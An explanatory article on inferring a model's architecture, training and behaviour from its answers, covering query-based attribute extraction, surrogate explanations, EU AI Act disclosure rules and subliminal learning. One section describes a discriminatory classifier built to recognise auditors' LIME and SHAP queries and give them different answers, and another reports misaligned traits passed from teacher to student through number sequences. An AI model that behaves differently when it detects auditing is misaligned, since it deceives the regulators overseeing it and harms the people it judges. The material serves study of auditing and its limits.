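# Inferring a model's architecture, training and behavioural properties from its answers

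## What a model's answers can and cannot reveal

Inferring a machine-learning model's properties from its answers means sending it inputs and studying the outputs to work out facts such as its size, training data or honesty. Most people who use a commercial AI system see only their inputs and its answers, and the company keeps the rest private.

Nearly all the models in question are neural networks, which are functions from numbers to numbers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output one probability for each possible label. The network computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The weights start out random. Training compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusts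 the weights, a little at a time, to shrink the difference. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network keeps computing the same function. A language model works on pieces of text called tokens. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

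### What an outsider sees

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible to an outsider but whose weights, code and training records are not. A query is one input and the output the model returns for it.

Black boxes differ in their access level, which is how much each answer shows. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits receives a smudged figure that could be a 4 or a 9. At the lowest access level, an outsider sees only the label "4". A ranking would also show that 9 came second and 7 third. Full probabilities would show that 4 received 52% and 9 received 45%, so the two were close. For a language model, the lowest level is the text alone, the next adds the probability of the chosen token, and the highest gives the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

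*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) measured how the detail in a classifier's answers affects what can be inferred from them. A second model guessed twelve facts about the construction and training of each of 1,000 small classifiers, using each classifier's answers to 100 ordinary digit images. Random guessing would score 34.9% on average. The second model scored 73.4% from full probabilities, 69.7% from the ranking of the digits by probability, and 39.5% from the top label alone. Rankings thus preserved about nine-tenths of the advantage over chance, so hiding the exact probabilities but leaving the order visible conceals rather little, at least for classifiers this small. Hiding everything except the top label removed most of the advantage, though specially designed images recovered some of it.

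### Attributes, copies and behaviour

Oh and colleagues introduced the term model attribute for a fact about a model's construction or training, and they sorted attributes into architecture, optimisation and data. Architecture covers the number and type of layers, the non-linear function inside the units and the total count of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Optimisation covers which algorithm adjusted the parameters and how many examples went into each adjustment (the batch size). Data covers which training examples the developer used and how many. Architectural facts are structural properties of a model, while facts about optimisation and data are procedural properties because they describe the training process. For example, if a phone app names plants from photographs, its network's 50 layers are a structural property and its developer's use of only European plant pictures is a procedural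 one.

Someone could also copy the app without learning any of this. A rival could photograph 50,000 plants, record the name the app gives each one, and train a new network on the pairs. Building a second model that reproduces the first one's outputs is called mimicry, and a copy made simple enough for people to read is usually called a surrogate. Oh and colleagues point out that the copier has to assume an architecture and a training set before starting, whereas their own work tries to discover both. A good copy is therefore poor evidence of how the original was built. The rival's app might agree with the original on every plant in the country but have a fifth as many layers.

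Recovering a model's exact weights, the numbers inside it, is more ambitious. This is easy for a taxi fare calculator that adds a fixed charge to a rate per kilometre, because a passenger can work out both numbers from quotes for two trips of different lengths. But the passenger has to know the form of the formula beforehand, and a large neural network has billions of unknowns rather than two.

A behavioural property is a general fact about what a model does across inputs, such as its honesty, its robustness to small changes in the input or its pursuit of some objective. For example, the plant app might return a confident species name for any picture, even one of a teapot. This property depends only on the function the app computes, so a complete list of the app's answers would show whether it has this property. (Honesty is a harder case, since it also seems to depend on what information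 the model holds and leaves out.) Nobody can compile the complete list, so a claim about behaviour generalises from the queries someone made to the many more that nobody made. Even the complete list may not be enough to determine a model's attributes.

### One function, many constructions

A very small network shows why. A common choice for the non-linear function inside a unit is relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). With two such units a network can compute the absolute value of a number:

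|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

For x = 3 the two terms are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3. As a network, this is one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with two units, whose results the output adds together with a weight of 1 each. Now replace the unit that computes relu(x) with two copies of itself, and give each copy half the output weight:

|x| = ½ relu(x) + ½ relu(x) + relu(−x)

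This network has three hidden units but gives the same answer as the two-unit network for every x, so no query can distinguish their widths at any access level. Response time might distinguish them, but it is not part of the answer.

Networks with different numbers of hidden units can give the same answers. For example, a unit can be replaced with ten copies of itself, each with a tenth of the original output weight. Networks of different depths can also give the same answers. Relu leaves any number that is zero or more unchanged, so |x| equals both relu(x) + relu(−x) and relu(relu(x) + relu(−x)), which has a second hidden layer. The function doesn't always determine the exact weights either, since ½ relu(2x) equals relu(x), although there are theorems on when it determines them up to changes of this sort that leave the answers the same. Even the weights would not be enough to determine procedural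 properties, which concern how a model was made, because a person could type in by hand the same four weights that training had found for the two-unit network.

Answers can carry information about how a model was built. When queried at −1, 0 and 1, the absolute-value network answers 1, 0 and 1. The output of a network with one hidden relu unit (and no direct connection from input to output) can rise or fall as x grows, but it cannot fall and then rise, so these three answers rule out a width of one. Similar mathematical limits can be informative for much larger models. If a language model computes 100,000 next-token scores as weighted sums of a few thousand numbers, the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways, no matter how many queries anyone makes. However, this reasoning gives only the smallest construction that could have produced the answers, and the developer may have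 built one larger than necessary.

To get further, an outsider has to rely on regularities in how real models come out of training. Training from random starting weights would almost never produce two exact copies of the same unit, so the three-unit network above is possible but unlikely in practice. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. In the finished classifier it normally does nothing, so a dropout layer places no limit on the outputs. Yet classifiers trained with dropout give recognisably similar outputs. The second model that Oh and colleagues trained could tell from 100 full-probability answers whether a classifier had dropout, with 94.6% accuracy against 50% for guessing.

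This kind of evidence depends on the target resembling the reference models, whose attributes the investigator already knows. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they start from a collection of models they expect to be at least somewhat similar to the black box. If a developer uses unusual methods or pads a network on purpose, the model doesn't follow the patterns found in the reference models, and the inference can be wrong without any sign of it in the answers.

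### Who wants to know

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes several groups that want AI companies to be more open. Researchers want to understand what makes one commercial model better than another at a task, and where harmful effects come from. Customers want assurance that a product does what the seller promised. Copyright holders want notice and payment when a developer uses their work. Regulators want to protect the public while preserving innovation and competition. But companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train and fine-tune their models.

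*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger note that businesses must keep records of their decisions so that agencies such as the tax authorities can oversee them. They hope for comparable internal records in AI systems, which would let people detect undesirable patterns before any harmful action. They also argue that developers should deploy a powerful system only if they understand its inner workings well enough to determine that it is not dangerously misaligned. A list of attributes falls far short of that understanding. An auditor who learns that a model has 80 layers and was trained on 15 trillion tokens still doesn't know whether it is honest. Attributes are useful for more modest tasks, such as checking a developer's declarations or tracing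 a fault to the data or parent model it came from.

Competitors have the clearest motive to infer a model's properties from its answers. Maienza writes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies more in how its developer trained it than in its source code. On that view, a model's procedural properties are often more valuable to a competitor than its code.

Knowing a model's architecture can help an attacker fool it. An attacker can change the label an image classifier gives a picture by adding a disturbance too faint for people to notice. The most effective methods need access to the classifier's internals, but a disturbance made for one network often works on another, and Oh and colleagues found that it transfers better within an architectural family than across families. An attacker who knows the target's family can therefore develop the disturbance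 on networks from that family. The same knowledge would help people keep recognition software from identifying the faces in their photographs.

Developers can cite such attacks as a plausible reason for secrecy. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a system's design may make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. They trace this objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even after the enemy obtains the system. Attribute inference strengthens their case because a patient attacker can learn some of what is hidden through ordinary use, while the public, who will never send the necessary queries, stay uninformed.

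### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products, to disclose some information about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation that covers the training and testing process, and must supply it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The provider must also give a separate set of information to companies that build the model into their products, known as downstream providers, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI sets the minimum information for the authorities, and Annex XII sets the minimum for downstream providers. Providers that release their weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duties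 to authorities and downstream providers, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which providers may follow voluntarily, turns Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI into a single questionnaire. The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each entry:

| Attribute | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
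|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | general description | general description | general description |
| Parameter count | to two significant figures | one of eight size bands | one of eight size bands |
| Training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for | description | description | nothing |
| Amount of training data | to two significant figures | to one significant figure | nothing |
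| Computation used in training | to two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Earlier model it modifies, if any | name | name | name |

Downstream providers receive the entries meant for them by default, while the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them. The recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words, so it may say little more than that the model is a transformer.

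The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the information downstream providers must receive, but the form gives them only a range for the parameter count, and the top range covers everything above one trillion. Article 53's protection of trade secrets may explain the difference. Still, adherence to the Code is, by its own terms, not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

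Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find a principle of proportionality in these tiers, with more sensitive information going to fewer recipients, who must keep it confidential. The public is the widest audience and receives the least sensitive information. In the European Commission's (2025) template for the public summary, providers choose a range for the amount of each type of training data, such as text or images. Article 53 does not require providers to publish a model's architecture, parameter count or optimiser. Researchers and ordinary users who want those facts must rely on what the developer volunteers or infer them.

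Regulators are in a stronger position than they were a few months ago. In May 2026 they still depended on companies to volunteer access to the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. If the documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can request access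 through an API (the interface outside software uses to query a model) or by further means, including source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. An evaluator with only the API would have to check a declared parameter count without seeing inside the model.

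## Explaining a model by imitating it

An evaluator who can only send queries to a model can train a simple model, called a surrogate, on the answers and inspect that instead. People have explained neural networks this way since the 1990s. The results can be useful, but a surrogate can closely match the original model's answers and the explanation drawn from it can still be wrong about why the original gives them.

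### Growing a tree from a network's answers

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, such as "is the patient over 50?", until it reaches a leaf, an end point that carries a label. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree by querying a network. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms learn from a fixed set of examples. Each question divides the set, so the questions near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating more inputs and using the network to label them.

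TREPAN first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's own answers. It then picks the leaf where another question could help most, using the score

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Here reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which the tree gives the network's answer. A leaf that receives 20% of inputs and agrees with the network on 70% of them scores 0.06, so it takes priority over a leaf that receives 5% and agrees on 40%, which scores 0.03. TREPAN then generates inputs that would reach the chosen leaf. If the path to it runs through "over 50" and "smoker", every generated patient is a smoker over 50. Once there are at least 1,000 labelled examples, TREPAN searches for the question that best separates the labels. A question can combine conditions, such as "do at least two of these three hold?" In Craven and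 Shavlik's experiments, the tree stopped growing at 15 questions, or earlier if nearly all the inputs at each leaf had the same label.

For a whole surrogate g and the model f that it copies, fidelity is

fidelity = (number of test inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs)

Accuracy compares answers with the truth, whereas fidelity compares them with the original model's answers, mistakes included. Craven and Shavlik measured both on four tasks, and also grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm:

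| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Because the promoter task has only two possible labels, the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the sequences. These disagreements raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity to the network, which makes it a worse explanation. The networks were also tiny, with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units.

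Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, refined how the algorithm generates inputs. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can combine values that rarely occur together. Bastani and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to the real data and drew new inputs from that. They proved that, with enough samples, their tree approaches the one that the same procedure would grow from unlimited queries, although that tree may still match the black box poorly if it is too small. The trees also varied between runs. When the researchers repeatedly extracted trees from one diabetes model, 67% of corresponding nodes were identical even at the larger sample size, compared with 25% for an older method.

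The diabetes model was a random forest, which predicts by a vote among many decision trees. In the tree extracted from it, diagnoses such as a fungal nail infection lowered the predicted risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. A physician knew of no medical link but suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received preventive advice. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data. Someone using the forest might therefore withdraw preventive care from patients who appear to be at low risk only because they have been receiving it.

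In another experiment, Bastani and colleagues copied a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree's decisions depended on the cart's position, which should make no difference. Position and velocity were highly correlated in the simulation, so the tree could have used position where the controller used velocity. They compared the tree's answers to their questions with the controller's, and the answers matched. In both cases, the surrogate suggested what to look for, and the evidence came from checking the original model.

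They also claimed that a tree which approximates a black box well "mirrors the computation" inside it. This is too strong, because the absolute-value networks described earlier give the same output for every input but compute it differently, and a small tree doesn't work like a forest of voting trees. A month later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, claimed only that a good copy reflects the complex model's statistical properties. This weaker claim is easier to defend, at least for inputs like those used to make the copy.

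### Copying one prediction at a time

There may be no small decision tree that matches a complicated model on every input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates the model only near a single input.

To explain why a classifier gave a text some label, LIME makes many altered versions of the text by deleting words at random, and records the probability the classifier gives the label each time. It then fits a linear model, which adds up one weight for each word still present. Formally, the explanation ξ(x) of the prediction for input x is

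ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

G is the family of simple models allowed as explanations. f(z) is the classifier's probability for the altered text z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain. L adds up the squared errors of the simple model g, each weighted by πₓ(z). This weight falls as the distance D between z and the original text grows, and σ controls how quickly it falls. Ω(g) penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations that use up to a chosen number of words and to infinity for those that use more.

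Suppose a spam filter gives "claim your prize today" a 90% probability of being spam. Without "prize" the probability falls to 30%, and without "today" it falls to 89%. If the effects of the words roughly add up, LIME will give "prize" a weight of about 0.6 and "today" about 0.01.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on a quirk of the dataset, so it was unlikely to be as accurate on other text.

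LIME can only describe behaviour in terms of the parts it removes. For images it greys out patches, so it can't explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia tone isn't in any particular patch. LIME's linear model also fits badly where the classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to the random choice of altered inputs, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should account for.

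### High fidelity and the wrong feature

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and ignores everything else. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 missed a payment, and 280 of these have a prepaid phone. Only 30 of the other 700 have one. Now take a surrogate that refuses everyone with a prepaid phone. It agrees with the bank's model on the 280 applicants who have both a missed payment and a prepaid phone, and on the 670 who have neither:

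fidelity = (280 + 670) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

Anyone who reads this surrogate will conclude that the bank penalises prepaid phones. An applicant with a missed payment might then switch to a phone contract, and the bank would still refuse her.

Now the bank expands to a city where half the applicants have prepaid phones, whether or not they have missed a payment. If 300 of 1,000 applicants there have missed one, the surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 150 of them and on 350 of the other 700. Its fidelity has fallen to 50%, no better than chance, although the bank's model has not changed.

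Testing the surrogate on more applicants from the first city would not have revealed the problem. A better test is to submit one application twice, changing only the phone. The bank's answer stays the same, so the phone can't be the reason for it.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real example. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate for COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and that race is correlated with both of those factors. COMPAS may therefore make no use of race beyond these correlations.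 (She says only that this is possible, since the formula is secret.)

Rudin's general objection is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Nobody would need the original model if a surrogate matched it perfectly, and any other surrogate misrepresents it somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and she argues that people who can't tell whether their explanation is correct shouldn't trust it or the model.

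The 10% disagreement is less troubling for anyone with query access, because an applicant can run her own case through both models and see whether they agree. But she can't tell from their agreement whether they used the same features, which seems to be the more serious part of the objection. Rudin makes this point and suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

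For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place. A model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Her argument is strong when the data consist of a few meaningful features. It is less useful for studying language models, because nobody has a comparably simple replacement for one.

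Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that falsehood alone can't be the problem, because many false assumptions are useful in science. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

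To tell such cases apart, Sullivan uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that a good simplification distorts only things that make no difference to the outcome. The prepaid-phone surrogate breaks this rule because it leaves out missed payments, the only thing that does make a difference. Sullivan finds that LIME and similar methods often break it too, as do counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. Her reply therefore defends simplification in general, but leaves many of the explanations Rudin had in mind undefended.

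In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli is more sympathetic to current practice. He argues that researchers are broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness, given how opaque these networks are. That seems reasonable for a developer who wants a rough idea of where to look for faults, but much less so for the loan applicant who is about to change her phone contract.

### Models built to fool the copier

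None of the models discussed so far was designed to interfere with attempts to copy it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and has to give regulators query access to it. The regulators use LIME or SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Both methods query the classifier with randomly altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real cases. For example, LIME might generate a defendant with 2.4 previous arrests.

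Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial inputs and used it to build a two-faced classifier:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier f decides by race alone, while ψ decides by an invented feature uncorrelated with race. Real defendants get decisions from f, and most of LIME's queries get answers from ψ.

They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, with an f that labelled defendants high risk if and only if they were African-American. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the invented feature received a weight of 0.42. The classifier built to fool LIME gave the same label as f for every real case in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack shifted the attribution away from race for 84% of defendants,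 and the classifier built to fool SHAP matched f on only 91% of real cases.

The attack works only with a fairly accurate detector, and classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a company has to guess which method the regulator will use. The test of changing only the applicant's phone would also be harder to detect, since the altered application still looks ordinary. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, for instance in *SHLIME*. But with other methods too, if a model can recognise an auditor's queries, its answers to them may be poor evidence of how it treats everyone else.

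### A function or a fact

Mimicry and attribute extraction both begin with a list of queries, but mimicry produces a function that can label new inputs, while attribute extraction produces a fact about the original model, such as "it has three convolutional layers". To mimic a model, someone chooses a family of models, such as decision trees with at most 15 questions, and then finds a member of that family that fits the original's answers well.

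Anyone with query access to the original model can measure a surrogate's fidelity, but usually only the developer knows enough about the original to check an inferred attribute.

A good copy is poor evidence of the original's attributes, as with the plant app, but inferred attributes can help someone make a better copy. Oh and colleagues call the two approaches complementary because their metamodel, which predicts attributes from answers, can supply settings that a copier would otherwise have to guess, such as the number of convolutional layers or the optimiser. This helps someone who wants a copy that behaves like the original in detail. It helps much less with a surrogate meant for human readers, where the copier chooses a small tree because people can read it.

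### Traits passed on through unrelated answers

For language models, the weights a copy starts from can matter as well as its architecture. The evidence is subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on what remains, which means they take a finished model and train it a little further. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it may answer "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

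The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, for example when both were GPT-4.1, according to Nature Asia. It also extended beyond a fondness for cats to harmful behaviour. Nature Asia reports that students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

So the number sequences carried information about the teacher's behaviour that a human reader would not notice. But an outsider would generally need a student with the teacher's starting weights to recover it by imitation. A student with different starting weights might continue the sequences just as well without acquiring the teacher's interest in cats. A close match on one kind of query would then be very weak evidence that the copy shared the teacher's other traits.

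Even a shared starting point isn't always enough. Nief and colleagues studied students fine-tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

In LoRA, B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. Two replies can give the same answer in different words, so the researchers counted how often replies named the target animal instead of measuring exact agreement. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, named wolves in 8.9% of its replies before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them in 1.0% of replies at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

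The system prompt also affected the result. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model it is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When tested without that prompt, the student named wolves in only 12.9% of replies.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context. Their evidence supports this for the open-weight models they tested, but the question remains open for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Whether or not the conclusion holds for GPT-4.1, the results are a problem for mimicry. Students with the same teacher and starting weights differed widely in how often they named wolves, depending on the rank of the LoRA correction. A trait's presence or absence in a copy may therefore reflect how someone made the copy rather than what the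 original is like.

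## A classifier trained to read the attributes of other classifiers

Oh and colleagues trained a metamodel on answers from thousands of classifiers whose construction they knew, whereas a surrogate is trained on the answers of one model. They could then send the same queries to an unfamiliar classifier and use the metamodel to predict its attributes from the answers. Ateniese and colleagues had done something similar in 2015 with a decision tree that inferred facts about training data. Oh and colleagues extended the idea to architecture and optimisation.

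In 2019 Oh and colleagues published a version of this work as a chapter in the book *Explainable AI*. They note that most research on interpretability assumes users can either train a readable model themselves or inspect the internals of a finished one. They wanted to help users who can only send queries. These users would learn how a classifier is built but not why it makes any particular decision. For example, knowing that a network has three convolutional layers doesn't explain why it mistook a 4 for a 9.

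### The reference models

The classifiers all label handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Each begins with two to four convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, 3 or 5 pixels wide, across the image and compute weighted sums at every position. Some then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. The next two to four layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives all of the previous layer's outputs, and may use dropout. A final layer produces a probability for each of the ten digits.

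Oh and colleagues varied all of these choices, along with the activation function (the non-linear function inside each unit), for which they used relu and three alternatives. They also used three optimisers (SGD, Adam and RMSprop, which are different rules for adjusting the weights), three batch sizes and seven training sets. The training sets were the full 60,000 MNIST training images, either half of them, or any one of four quarters. This gives

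4 activations × 2 (dropout) × 2 (pooling) × 2 grid sizes × 3 × 3 (layer counts) × 3 optimisers × 3 batch sizes × 7 training sets = 18,144 combinations

With 1,000 possible random seeds for each combination, there were over 18 million possible classifiers. The researchers trained 10,000 of them, at about five minutes each. They threw out those with less than 98% accuracy, which left 8,582, and then built ensembles by combining classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The final collection had 11,282 models. Each had twelve labels: the nine choices above, whether it was an ensemble, its parameter count and the size of its training set.

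Discarding the weak classifiers also meant that average accuracy hardly varied with any attribute. The largest difference was about 0.4 percentage points, between classifiers trained on all the images and those trained on a quarter of them. Accuracy at recognising digits therefore gave a metamodel little information about a classifier's attributes.

The researchers used 5,000 models to train the metamodel and 1,000 others as black boxes. In the main experiment they split the models at random, so an ensemble could be among the black boxes while one of its members was in the training set. This would make the test slightly easier.

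### Learning from answers to ordinary images

The researchers named their methods kennen, which means "to know" in German and "to dig out" in Korean. The simplest version, kennen-o, uses ordinary images and learns only from the outputs. It sends every classifier the same 100 images, picked at random from the MNIST validation set. Each answer consists of ten probabilities, so each classifier is represented by a list of 1,000 numbers in a fixed order.

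The metamodel is a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and it makes a separate prediction for each attribute. Training chooses its weights θ to

minimise over θ:  E_f [ Σₐ L( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀); θ), yₐ ) ]

Here f is a reference model, x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the images, yₐ is the true value of attribute a for that model, and mₐ is the metamodel's prediction of it. The sum runs over the twelve attributes, and E_f is the average over reference models. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the metamodel gave to the true value. If a classifier has dropout and the metamodel gave that a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. With a probability of 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30.

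Suppose that, when shown a particular smudged 4, classifiers trained with Adam nearly always give 9 a probability below 1%, while those trained with SGD give it about 5%. That one number would be good evidence about the optimiser. The metamodel can combine many weaker patterns of this kind across all 1,000 numbers.

### Designing the images

Another version, kennen-i, searches for a single input that makes a classifier reveal one attribute through the digit it chooses. For max-pooling, the researchers looked for an image that classifiers with max-pooling would label "1" and classifiers without it would label "0":

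minimise over images x:  E_f [ L( f(x), yₐ ) ]

This is almost the same objective as in ordinary training of a digit classifier, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Starting from an MNIST image, the researchers calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the reference models' answers, and adjust the pixels so that more of those models choose the digit that stands for their own attribute value. They then bring any pixel that is too dark or too bright back into the valid range, and repeat. The calculation needs the reference models' weights, which the researchers have because they trained those models, but the target only has to label the finished image.

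For max-pooling, that one label gives the right answer 94.8% of the time. But each image works for only one attribute, and the ten digit labels can distinguish at most ten values of it. The finished images also look nothing like handwriting, so a provider that watches for unusual queries might notice them.

The third method, kennen-io, optimises 100 images and a metamodel together:

minimise over x₁, …, x₁₀₀ and θ:  E_f [ Σₐ L( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀); θ), yₐ ) ]

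Kennen-io starts with a trained kennen-o metamodel. Training then alternates between updating the query images and updating the metamodel's weights, switching after every 50 passes through the reference models. Because the metamodel predicts the attributes from the answers, one set of images can serve for all twelve attributes, and an attribute can have more than ten values.

### What the metamodels recovered

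The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 black boxes for nine of the attributes, and the average over all twelve. The kennen-i column uses one query per attribute, and the other columns use 100 queries in total.

| Attribute | Chance | kennen-o, all probabilities | kennen-o, top label | kennen-i, top label | kennen-io, all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 31.2% | 43.5% | 88.4% |
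| Max-pooling | 50.0% | 94.9% | 58.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Grid size in convolutions | 50.0% | 84.6% | 49.9% | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| Parameter count (8 bands) | 12.5% | 41.7% | 19.6% | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Ensemble or single model | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 60.2% |
| Optimiser | 33.3% | 71.8% | 36.1% | 45.7% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 35.3% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 73.8% | 33.3% | 42.6% | 84.8% |
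| Which training set | 14.3% | 90.0% | 30.7% | 29.3% | 95.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 39.5% | 52.7% | 80.1% |

The most surprising results are for procedural properties such as the optimiser and batch size. These play no part in a finished classifier's calculations, yet kennen-o identified the optimiser 71.8% of the time and the batch size 50.4%. It also picked the correct training set out of seven 90.0% of the time. None of the classifiers had trained on the query images, so the metamodel wasn't detecting which of those images a classifier had seen. However, it had been trained on hundreds of reference models for each of the seven datasets, and couldn't have described a dataset outside that set.

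Kennen-o was barely better than guessing when it received only the top label. Every classifier in the collection labels at least 98% of validation images correctly, so nearly all of them give the same labels on 100 images. The least likely digit varies more, and kennen-o averaged 54.4% when it received only that. Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal, but for ordinary images this relies on the least likely label, which few services would have reason to report. The results from designed images support the conclusion better, since kennen-i averaged 52.7% from top labels alone. It did best on max-pooling and grid size, perhaps because both are closely tied to the spatial structure of the image, as the researchers suggest.

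For kennen-o, using more than about 500 queries improved accuracy little, and the choice of ordinary images made little difference. Accuracy was still rising at 5,000 reference models, though with diminishing returns. Training a reference model takes much more compute than making a query, so the method would be harder to use on models much larger than a digit classifier.

### Targets unlike the reference models

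An outsider can't be sure that the reference models cover the target. To see how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained metamodels on classifiers with some attribute values and tested them on classifiers with others. They reported the results as normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (E − C) ÷ (R − C) × 100%

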